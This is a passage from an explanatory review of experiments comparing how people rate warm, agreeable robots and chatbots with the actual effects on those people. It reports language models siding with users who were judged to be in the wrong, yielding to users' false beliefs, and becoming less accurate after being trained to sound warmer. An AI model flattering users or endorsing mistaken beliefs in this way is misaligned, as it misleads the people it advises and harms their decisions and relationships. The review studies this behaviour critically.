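The impression grew with repeated encounters. Average ratings of statements about Ava's understanding rose from 3.48 after one encounter with the polite version to 3.80 after six, while the small increase for the assertive version could have been chance. But all the encounters took place within about 90 minutes, when the robot was still a novelty. Fiore and colleagues describe an earlier study in which children's sense of a robot's social presence declined over five weeks of playing games with it. That robot had limited abilities, and the children may have had time to discover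 this.

### What people rate and what they rely on

People can use a machine's reliability without giving it credit for being reliable. In *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine*, Abubshait and Wiese (2017) showed students a face that glanced left or right before a letter appeared on one side of the screen, and asked them to identify the letter as fast as they could. For some students, the glance correctly predicted the letter's side 80 percent of the time. For the others, it did so 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. Each student worked with one mostly human face and one mostly robotic face. Before and after working with each face, they rated on an eight-point scale whether it had a mind.

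The researchers analysed data from 63 students, who rated the human-looking face far higher at the start (6.18 against 3.14). The reliability of a face's glances had no detectable effect on the ratings, even after 160 trials with each face, but it did affect how quickly the students responded. They responded 26 milliseconds faster when the letter appeared where a reliable face was looking than when it appeared on the other side, but only 15 milliseconds faster with an unreliable face. Whether the face looked human made no difference to their speed.

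Seeming to have a mind is not the same as seeming warm, and no student met both a reliable and an unreliable face, so none could compare the two. Even so, a developer who had collected only the ratings would have learned which face looked human but not which one was useful. Experience did weaken the influence of appearance, as the gap between the two faces' ratings had shrunk by almost half after the task, to 5.29 against 3.63.

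### Responsive and empty cues

None of these results shows whether nods must be well timed to raise ratings. If random nods also work, the ratings are very easy to manipulate, whereas a machine that has to time its nods must at least track the person in some way.

A research group at the University of Southern California built a virtual character called the Rapport Agent. It listens silently on a screen while a person retells the events of a video they have just watched. The system detects the speaker's voice, head movements and posture, and responds with nods and mirrored movements (Gratch, Okhmatovskaia and Duncan, *Virtual Humans for the Study of Rapport in Cross Cultural Settings*). It bases this feedback on shallow features of voice and movement, with no deep model of what the speaker is doing (Gratch, Okhmatovskaia and colleagues, *Virtual Rapport*), so a speaker who talked nonsense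 with the same tone and movements would get the same nods.

Gratch, Wang and colleagues (2007), in *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents*, then asked whether rapport depends on the amount of positive feedback or on its connection to what the speaker does. They found that the connection mattered, and that the responsive character was as good at creating rapport as human listeners. A companion paper, *Can virtual humans be more engaging than real ones?* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007), reports that a simple character that gave positive feedback without following the story could produce even stronger effects than a face-to-face conversation. The human listener was a stranger, and telling a story to a stranger can be awkward, so this was perhaps not a very demanding standard.

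These experiments are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that ratings of sociability track superficial cues. People could tell whether a listener was responding to them, and they did not rate it higher just for nodding. But their ratings of rapport did not differ between a listener who followed the story and one that responded only to the sound of their speech.

Jensen (2018), in *Effects of Contingent Robot Response to the Situatedness of Human-Robot Interactions*, examined both ratings and behaviour. At a university in Brussels, 28 people taught a small humanoid robot to form English sentences with Lego blocks that stood for words. For one group, the robot looked wherever the participant looked. For another, it kept its gaze still and nodded in response to what the participant said and did. For the third, it looked around at random. All three versions read the words on the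 blocks aloud.

Participants' questionnaire ratings hardly differed between the robots. They rated the one that followed their gaze about a point friendlier, on a seven-point scale, than the one that looked around at random. This was the only significant difference among twelve questions, so it could easily be a fluke. They rated the session with the random-gaze robot as slightly more fun and engaging, but not significantly so.

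Their teaching differed much more clearly. People whose gaze the robot followed made about 11 more explanatory remarks, such as telling it that "John" was the subject of the sentence, than people with the random robot. They also referred more often to earlier events in the lesson. With the other two robots, participants tended to hold up a block, wait for the robot to read it, and praise it for getting the word right. Jensen concludes that people treated the gaze-following robot as a partner who shared their view of the lesson so far, perhaps without being aware of it. The nodding robot also responded at appropriate moments but did not have this effect, so the type of response mattered as well as its timing.

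It is reasonable for people to respond to such cues, and unfair to call the cues "superficial" when they are connected to what the robot has perceived. A robot that looks where someone is looking has registered the direction of their gaze. A person who infers this is right, and can save effort by not checking whether the robot has seen each block. Gaze and timing are also useful evidence of attention between people, which is presumably why we rely on them.

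The problem arises when people infer from a robot's attention that it understands. The robot in Brussels read the blocks equally well in all three versions. Following someone's gaze did not make it better at grammar, but people still gave it a fuller grammar lesson when it did. Jensen warns that the more aware of its situation a robot appears, the more people expect it to perceive, understand and do, which can lead them to overestimate it.

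Even a small sign of awareness can improve how people rate a robot. In another of Jensen's experiments, a robot gave instructions for building a Lego figure and asked participants whether they liked playing with Lego. One version brought up their answer at the end and also remarked on the weather. The other asked the same question but never mentioned the answer again. People judged the version that recalled their answer to be more aware, social and interactive. Storing an answer and repeating it later takes almost no understanding, and an assistant that remembers facts about its users can do this in every conversation.

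People did not give credit for every informative cue, however. Jensen also had participants assemble a children's stool with an industrial robot that fetched the legs. In one version the robot looked at where its arm was about to go, and in the other its gaze followed the arm. Participants could use the robot's forward glance to predict its next movement, but they did not treat it as a sign that the robot understood their shared plan. A further experiment with the same equipment made the robot more capable rather than more expressive, by letting it change course when participants gestured that it had made a mistake. This changed how people saw the robot and interacted with it. Ratings can therefore respond to real ability, at least when the ability is visible and the person needs it.

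A text conversation has no gaze or nodding, but its friendly phrases can be contingent in the same sense. Since people in the laboratory noticed empty feedback, raters may well mark down a stock phrase that could follow any message. But they have no similar reason to mark down a sympathetic sentence that fits the message, and a language model can easily write one whether the advice after it is good or bad. This makes the laboratory finding less reassuring for text assistants.

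### Wanting to meet the robot again

Robot studies also bear on return visits, which developers may treat as a sign that an assistant was useful. As noted earlier, Scheunemann and colleagues found that warmth predicts people's choice of robot. They used a small ball-shaped robot that rolled around a table, and their 36 participants could nudge it with a wand. Each participant met three versions that behaved so similarly they were hard to tell apart, then said which one they would choose to interact with again.

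Three versions of the robot received 11, 7 and 13 votes, and five people had no preference. Knowing which version a person had rated warmest removed about 18 percent of the uncertainty about their choice, compared with 14 percent for competence and 6 percent for likeability. The researchers had deliberately made the versions similar so that one obviously better robot would not attract both the high ratings and the votes.

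The result for competence is odd because the robot had no task. It was exploring its own movements, and the researchers say that any rating of competence would surprise them. People still differed in how competent they thought each version was, and they tended to choose the one they had rated highest. The same people gave both answers in one session, so the correlation could come from a general liking for one version. Still, the result shows that people can prefer to return to a machine they consider warm and competent when it has done nothing for them.

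### Sociable tutors and what children learned

Most laboratory studies of robots and virtual agents measure only people's impressions of the machine or their behaviour towards it. Few measure whether participants were better off afterwards. Studies of teaching are an exception, because tests before and after the lesson can show how much participants learned.

*The Impact of Robot Tutor Nonverbal Social Behavior on Child Learning* (Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme, 2017) compared five tutors who taught 57 children aged eight and nine to identify prime numbers. One was a human, and the other four were the same model of humanoid robot with different behaviour. The "social" robot imitated an expert human tutor, with plenty of eye contact and gestures, and used the child's name. The "asocial" robot made just as many social gestures but at the wrong times, such as waving in the middle of an explanation.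 It also avoided the child's gaze and gave blunt, repetitive feedback. Of the remaining two robots, one was designed to score as high as possible and the other as low as possible on nonverbal immediacy, a measure of behaviour that creates closeness, such as looking at someone, leaning forward and gesturing.

In an online survey, 157 adults each watched 42 seconds of one tutor and answered 16 questions about its nonverbal behaviour. Learning here means the children's average improvement on a 12-number test, divided by the spread of their scores.

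| Tutor | Adults' rating of nonverbal behaviour | Children's learning |
|---|---|---|
| Low-immediacy robot | 40.2 | 0.30 |
| High-immediacy robot | 48.4 | 0.67 |
| "Social" robot | 49.0 | 0.51 |
| "Asocial" robot | 48.5 | 0.89 |
| Human | 47.7 | 0.89 |

Children tended to learn more from the tutors with higher ratings (a correlation of 0.70), although with only five tutors this is not statistically significant. Kennedy and colleagues interpret it as a trend in favour of sociable tutors. But the trend depends entirely on the low-immediacy robot, which had a dull voice, made no gestures and leaned away. Without it, the correlation among the other four tutors is −0.77. Of those four, children learned least from the social robot, which had the highest rating of all five.

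The negative figure is weak evidence. The four ratings lie within 1.3 points of one another, and each tutor taught only 11 or 12 children, so chance could have produced the order. A safer conclusion is that the ratings were useful for identifying one poor tutor but not for choosing among the rest. This is a problem for training, which keeps selecting among candidates after the obviously poor ones have been removed.

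The ratings failed to separate the social and asocial robots partly because the questionnaire covered whether a tutor gestures or makes eye contact, but not whether the timing is right, so a badly timed wave still counts. The scale comes from research on human teachers, where good timing can usually be assumed. That assumption doesn't hold for robots, so a measure that works between people may not work when a machine produces the behaviour.

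The asocial robot's success at teaching is harder to explain. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the social robot's new gestures during lessons may have distracted children who had rarely seen a robot. They also suggest that frequent gaze and gestures may have raised expectations that a robot with a motionless face could not meet. The robots also differed in their spoken feedback, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of gesture or gaze. Novelty could have affected the ratings too, since people have no clear idea how much a robot normally moves.

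Other research gives some reason to expect benefits from sociable teaching. Kennedy and colleagues cite a review of more than 80 studies of human teachers, with nearly 25,000 participants, that linked nonverbal immediacy to learning. Results for robots are more mixed. In one earlier experiment they describe, children learned significantly more of a new language from a robot that gestured, encouraged them and expressed emotion. In another, children preferred a robot that talked to them sociably but learned no more from it than from one that did not.

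*Can Virtual Human Build Rapport and Promote Learning?* (Wang and Gratch, 2009), from the group that built the Rapport Agent, reports a similar result for teaching. Learners worked with a virtual human that responded with attentive nonverbal feedback. It established rapport but did not improve their results, so a developer who judged it by rapport would have considered it a success. Learners who felt more rapport were more confident in their abilities, and more confident learners did better. Rapport may therefore help by building confidence, but confident people may also find it easier to feel rapport.

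In one of Jensen's experiments, ratings and benefit rose together. A mobile robot led participants around an office to collect objects. One version told them roughly where each object was. The other also watched them search and gave corrections such as "more to the right". People performed better with the corrections and felt they had more common ground with the robot. When participants did badly, they tended to blame the robot and rate it lower.

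These participants could see whether they had found the object, but someone asking about leftover antibiotics has no such check. Most colds clear up with or without treatment, so a person who follows the kind but mistaken advice will probably feel better within days and may conclude that the advice was right.

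## Experiments comparing users' ratings with effects on users

A person who follows advice to take leftover antibiotics and recovers can't tell whether the advice was good, but an experimenter can find out by comparing groups of users. Researchers have now made such comparisons with language models, recording both users' ratings of a model and its effects on them. Many of these effects are still measured by questionnaire, such as how willing someone feels to apologise, and only a few could be checked by a second person.

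### Missed errors in confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an answer's manner affects how many of its mistakes people notice. They gave models that are now several generations old hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Paid annotators marked errors in the resulting news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and the researchers checked a subset more carefully themselves. The annotators found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

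The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The annotators thought the cautious answers contained more errors, so a developer who relied on them would have preferred the less accurate answers. This comparison leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5 percent of answers to 24 percent with the cautious instruction, so the cautious model was not better in every respect.

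Separate groups rated the answers' overall quality and assertiveness, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. That alone doesn't prove bias, since a good answer may be justifiably assertive. An attention check, in which Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer to a different question, is more revealing. Annotators correctly marked the answer as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the question. This looks like the halo effect, and these annotators were doing much the same work as people who supply preference data.

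Assertiveness differs from warmth, since a warm answer can be hesitant, but the experiment is still relevant because the annotators were asked directly about facts and the answer's manner still influenced them. Current models make fewer crude mistakes, but this may not help raters much if the remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about people's own lives, where there is often no fact to check. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States and preregistered them, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

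The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done, and found that they did so 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. For every post, the forum's members had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases on average.

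In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the writer in one of four such quarrels and read a single reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it in a live chat with a model for eight turns. The endorsing model took users' side about as often as leading commercial systems do. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

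| What participants reported | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In relative terms, people rated endorsing replies about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to come back. They also had more trust in the model's ability and integrity. After the live chat, those who had talked to the endorsing model felt 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to make amends. Developers use quality ratings and return visits as signals, and the endorsing model did better on both quality ratings and willingness to return, even though it made people less willing to make amends.

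Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an endorsing one. This analysis was exploratory, but it measured behaviour and did not depend on people's reports about themselves. Endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

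Whether fewer apologies are a harm depends on who was at fault. In the imagined quarrels, the forum had ruled against the writer, but the live chat had no such outside judgement. The researchers asked participants for conflicts that resembled one of four examples, but nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have been right. Persuading those people to apologise would have been a disservice. The live chat is the more realistic experiment, but its evidence of harm is weaker.

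### Warm wording or taking the user's side

The first of the three experiments also tested whether a friendly tone has these effects by itself. Cheng and colleagues divided 804 participants into four groups. Each group got a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the user's conduct, in a tone that was either warm and human-like, with some emotion and informality, or neutral and machine-like. The warm, disapproving reply resembles the third answer about antibiotics, which was sympathetic about the cold but honest about the pills.

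Tone had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not significantly change the effect of endorsement. People's judgement shifted when the reply endorsed what they had done, whether it sounded friendly or machine-like. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that warmth itself causes this harm.

Tone also had no significant effect on the ratings of quality or on willingness to return. Participants rewarded agreement rather than friendliness, so a developer who removed every kind phrase from an assistant, or adjusted the ratings statistically for friendly wording, could still be left with ratings that reward agreement. The experiment detected no benefit from a kind tone in the disapproving reply either. This fits the earlier suspicion that a gentle correction satisfies people less when it concerns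 a quarrel than when it concerns a fact about viruses.

The only significant effect involving tone was on trust in the model's integrity, where endorsing replies had a smaller advantage if they were warm. This effect was barely significant, so it is weak evidence.

These null results could have missed a small effect, because the estimate for endorsement had a margin of error of about a third of a point either way, and the estimates for tone probably had similar margins. Participants also saw only a single reply about an imaginary quarrel, so warmth had little time to affect them. And because the researchers controlled whether each reply endorsed the user, the experiment can't show whether training a model to be warmer also makes it endorse users more often.

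*Science* later published a letter about the paper, Shaoshuai Meng's *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, which describes sycophancy as a predictable by-product of training on user preference. Meng's main criticism, as quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), was that online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people behave in real relationships, where they also flatter one another. Cheng and colleagues replied that no single human baseline is right for a system that people use as adviser, editor and neutral outsider. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict, and a second baseline, drawn from online workers, gave similar results. They left open whether friends would side with the user more or less often than the models do.

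Meng's criticism applies to the 49 percent figure, which compares models with people, but not to the three experiments, which compare one kind of reply with another. Meng also warned that less sycophantic assistants might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use. In the passages that Simanaitis quotes, Cheng and colleagues cite the tone experiment as evidence that a warm, friendly style does not explain their results.

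### A neutral reply for comparison

A bigger gap is that none of these experiments included a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read attempts at neutrality as mild approval, so they compared approving replies with disapproving ones. Part of the difference may therefore come from disapproving replies making people reconsider, rather than approving replies making them more stubborn.

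Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral version by having GPT-4o draft each answer and remove any validating language in a second pass. The neutral and sycophantic versions had the same instructions on tone. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or make them worse at seeing the other side, than a conversation with the neutral model did.

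The two teams measured different things, so this result doesn't contradict those in *Science*. But it suggests that much of the difference there could come from the benefit of an honest challenge rather than from harm done by flattery. That distinction matters less when deciding whether to train on ratings, because if users give lower ratings to replies that make them reconsider, training will remove the benefit even if flattery itself does no harm.

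Two further experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues show which ratings sycophancy affects. In the first, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral model. The sycophantic model scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making people feel valued. The difference was a negligible 0.07 for practical advice and new perspectives.

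In the second, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic model, a neutral one and one that challenged them, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic model. They were more likely than people who picked another model to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. A developer who recorded only the choice would have trained towards sycophancy, but also asking about the advice would have given some warning.

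### Accuracy, approval and finished work

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared users' approval with results that do not depend on users' opinions. They tested GPT-5.4-mini without added instructions and with each of three standing instructions. They instructed an "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and change its position only for a good reason. They instructed two sycophantic versions to support the user, one mildly and one strongly.

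The researchers first tested the versions on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. The objective version finished with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, the ordinary model 59.6 percent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 percent. Without this pressure, all four scored about the same on a test of general knowledge.

Next, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, the average rating for respect was 3.66 for the objective version and 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. People who used the objective version were also less satisfied than those who used any of the others. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher on respect, satisfaction or trust than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users often.

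Another 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written. An automated grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5, with no information about which version each person had used. Scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. The task, two short emails, may have been too easy to show a difference.

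The "accuracy-approval gap" in the paper's title combines accuracy scores from a simulated user, ratings from one group of people and emails from another. No participant is known to have rated a wrong answer above a right one. The instructions also changed tone and agreement at the same time, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

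*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which sycophantic help could make it harder for people to correct their misconceptions during a technical task. Whether someone still holds a misconception is the kind of result to measure in the antibiotics case. Few experiments so far have collected both a rating and an independently checked result from the same conversation, and the evidence that ratings mislead is stronger for attitudes and intentions than for finished work.

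### Feeling heard, and knowing who wrote the reply

People can rate the same reply differently depending on who they think wrote it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) compared replies from people and from AI, with and without a label saying who had written them. According to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, participants generally found the AI replies more supportive and responsive, but felt more heard when they believed a person had written the reply. When the labels were accurate, the two effects cancelled out, and participants felt equally heard by people and AI.

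*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a second experiment, apparently that of Rubin and colleagues (2025), in which AI wrote every reply and the researchers randomly labeled each one as human or AI. People found replies more empathetic when they were labeled as human. The more they suspected that AI had edited a "human" reply, the less empathetic they found it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people likewise rated advice with an AI label as less empathetic and less reliable than advice with a human label, each by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The label did not affect how easy they found the advice to understand.

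In the second experiment in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues told 801 participants that a reply came from either a person or an AI system, although AI had written all the replies. They wanted to test whether the label also changed how a reply affected people. The human label raised ratings of quality by 0.64 points and trust in the adviser's integrity by 1.09, but it did not significantly change how right participants felt they were or how willing they were to make amends.

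Labels are unlikely to distort preference data much, because annotators usually compare two answers that they know come from AI. But the finding matters because if users can give an adviser low ratings and still be swayed by it, those ratings don't protect against bad advice.

These label experiments mostly show how people feel about a reply, and feeling heard is not evidence that someone's problem has become smaller. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* does mention an experiment with wider benefits, in which people who disclosed their emotions in a 25-minute conversation benefited emotionally and psychologically, whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI. But the benefit seems to have come from disclosing, so the experiment doesn't show that a warmer listener would have helped more.

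People also don't always seek out what they rate highly. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that people rated empathy from AI more highly but preferred to receive it from humans. A developer who relied on the ratings would have wrongly concluded that people preferred to receive empathy from AI.

### Relationship-seeking models over four weeks

Most of these experiments involve a single conversation, but many people use an assistant every day. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to vary how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user.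 Relationship-seeking is broader than warmth, since it also covered humour, claims of lived experience, expressions of feeling and signs of personal interest in the user.

The model had five settings, from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking. The table compares the average for the relationship-seeking settings with the average for the relationship-avoiding ones, in points out of 100.

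| What users reported | Lead of relationship-seeking models | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the lead |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell overall, and faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose overall, and faster with relationship-seeking models |

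People's ratings of the relationship-seeking models gradually fell, while their ratings of the others rose. The relationship-seeking models' lead was nearly three times as large after the first conversation as it was by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers typically use in training, overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run.

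Participants' attachment to the model lasted better than their liking for it. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. Those with relationship-seeking models also scored 5.8 points higher on desire for future AI companionship. About 23 percent of all participants came to want the model more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking behaviour produced an estimated one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people exposed to it.

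The month brought no detectable benefit to mental health. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, the difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was 0.00 standard deviations (±0.05), so even a small average benefit or harm is unlikely. Loneliness and social connection did not differ significantly either. Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood right after a conversation, but the effect shrank over the weeks. Attachment without measured harm is not obviously bad, since people are also attached to novels and football clubs. The lack of benefit is more worrying for someone who gives up time with friends in the hope of feeling better.

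People liked moderate relationship-seeking best and the strongest setting less, so a developer who trained on these ratings would probably not end up with the most effusive model possible. But attachment also peaked at the moderate setting, so the training would favor roughly the level of relationship-seeking at which users become most attached to the model.

Users found the friendlier models more engaging but not more helpful. This is evidence against a strong halo effect, and it suggests that asking about helpfulness separately can keep some of the influence of friendliness out of the score. The helpfulness score is still the users' opinion, though, and the political and personal conversations in the trial had no right answers to check it against.

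### Sycophantic advice over three weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues tested endorsement in the same way in their longest experiment. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Participants given a model discussed personal matters with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The topics involved possibly unwise behavior, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that uncritical approval could do harm.

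People who used the sycophantic model felt more understood, felt better after the sessions and were more inclined to act on the advice than those who used the neutral model. They also rated the conversations as more helpful, unlike users of relationship-seeking models in the British trial. The two trials differed in too many ways to compare directly, but the contrast fits the experiment on tone. Unlike friendliness, taking the user's side seems to raise ratings of usefulness, so asking users separately about helpfulness would probably not filter out sycophancy.

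Feeling understood by the sycophantic model did not bring the other benefits that often follow when a person makes someone feel understood. Its users felt no more understood by other people than users of the neutral model, were no more aware that they might be wrong, and reported similar general mood. They were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), although they spent as much time with others as before. The statistical analysis linked this lower satisfaction to how close the AI came to making people feel as understood as their friends and family did. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure and the difference is small, so the result needs to be replicated.

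In one trial, users came to feel more understood by the AI over three weeks of sycophantic advice, but in the other, they came to feel less understood over four weeks with relationship-seeking models. Perhaps people tire of a model's displays of personality sooner than they tire of its agreement. If so, collecting ratings later would correct for the appeal of personality but not for the appeal of agreement.

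What people think of advice matters more if they follow it, and many say they do. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people reported acting on a model's advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. In the study, the advice did not improve their wellbeing. However, *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

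### Voice, time spent and dependence

In a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, the warmer design did not do worse. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, some spoke to a voice with a neutral, professional manner, and some spoke to a more expressive and responsive "engaging" voice. People given the engaging voice used ChatGPT longest, averaging 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text.

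Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, users of either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those who typed. The difference in dependence was larger for the engaging voice. Among heavy users these advantages faded, and users of the neutral voice fared worst, socialising less and using the chatbot more compulsively than those who typed. Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may also do harm by failing to respond to an evident need for support.

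The trial is weaker evidence about warmth than it first appears. Empathetic messages were more common in text (47 percent) than with the engaging voice (43 percent) or the neutral voice (29 percent), so text was not the cold condition. The comparison also adjusts for time spent, which the voices affected, and such an adjustment can distort the results of a randomised experiment. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether any of the designs was better than using no chatbot.

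People who used the chatbot longer each day had worse results on every outcome the researchers measured. They ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the analysis adjusted for how they had started. The researchers did not assign people to long or short use, so a bad month may have led to longer conversations rather than the reverse. Either way, a developer who treated minutes of use as a sign of satisfaction would have counted people who were doing worse as more satisfied.

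Users who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it, and those who saw it as a friend were more dependent and socialised less. But those who thought it good at recognising and responding to their distress socialised more. These correlations come from an exploratory analysis, and Fang and colleagues present them as hypotheses. If they hold up, a single warmth score would combine an impression associated with socialising more and one associated with socialising less.

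## Experiments that train models for warmth or approval

The experiments on advice about quarrels left open whether training a model to be friendlier also changes what it says, such as how often it takes the user's side. Several teams have trained models to find out. Some trained a model to imitate warm text, some rewarded it when real people approved or reacted well, and others rewarded it for improving a simulated user's feelings.

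### Imitating warm answers

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to imitate warm answers. The models ranged from Llama-8b, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, to GPT-4o. To create the warm answers, they took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online and asked GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 answers in a warmer style without changing its meaning or accuracy.

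The researchers tested each model before and after training on questions with known answers. Errors rose by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The estimated average rise was 7.43 points, which meant about 60 percent more errors on average because the original models were wrong only 4 to 35 percent of the time, depending on the test. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models will answer that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warmer one might answer that it "can sometimes provide relief".

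The researchers also added sentences to the questions, such as a remark about feeling low or a wrong guess at the answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| The question and an emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.87 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
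| The question and admiration for the model | 5.24 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness significantly changed the gap, but anger and happiness did not. The person with the cold expresses both sadness and a false belief about antibiotics. The original models also made more errors when users stated a false belief, so warmth training made an existing weakness worse.

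The study's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43. The article does not explain this range, but its charts suggest that it describes the worst conditions for the most affected models. They show Qwen-32b losing more than 20 points in some conditions and GPT-4o losing fewer than 10 in all of them. The averages combine five models and four tests, so they are a better guide to the typical effect, which was 5 to 12 points depending on the message.

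The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who ran only these standard tests would probably have concluded that the training had changed only the models' tone.

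### Whether warmth caused the errors

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). Depending on the model and condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79 percent of the conditions.

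Warm answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. But each 100 characters changed errors by only 0.32 points, so length explains about half a point of the gap. After the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still raised errors by 6.99 points.

The cold models show that training on these conversations doesn't have to make a large model less accurate, but they don't show which part of the warm style reduced accuracy. The researchers' definition of warmth included validating language, empathy, informality and words like "we". A model trained to validate people's feelings may also start to validate their beliefs, even if friendly wording alone would have done no harm. The researchers suggest that warmth and reluctance to contradict tend to occur together in human writing, so a model that learns one may pick up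 the other.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that warmth gets too much blame. They added a control that the *Nature* study lacked by training models on ChatGPT's original, unrewritten answers. They used three models about the size of Llama-8b and 15,870 conversations from the same source.

The models that imitated the original answers also lost an average of 6.3 points across the three models on the tests of general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine, compared with 5.9 for those that imitated warm answers. For these models, the loss on factual questions seems to come from imitating old ChatGPT conversations, whatever their tone.

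This result does not overturn the *Nature* study, because the two teams' controls covered different models. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions only of their three larger models, while Shi and colleagues used only small models. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any training of this kind, while larger ones may lose it mainly after training on warm text. Shi and colleagues also turned the tests on misconceptions and medicine into multiple-choice questions, and warmth may reduce accuracy more when a model has to write its own answer. On general knowledge, however, both teams used open questions, and the warm and unmodified versions still lost about the same amount of accuracy.

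The newer study provides little evidence about false beliefs, where warmth did some of the most damage in the *Nature* study. Its sycophancy test was so hard for these models that the original Llama already gave the sycophantic answer 96 percent of the time, leaving almost no room for warmth to increase that rate.

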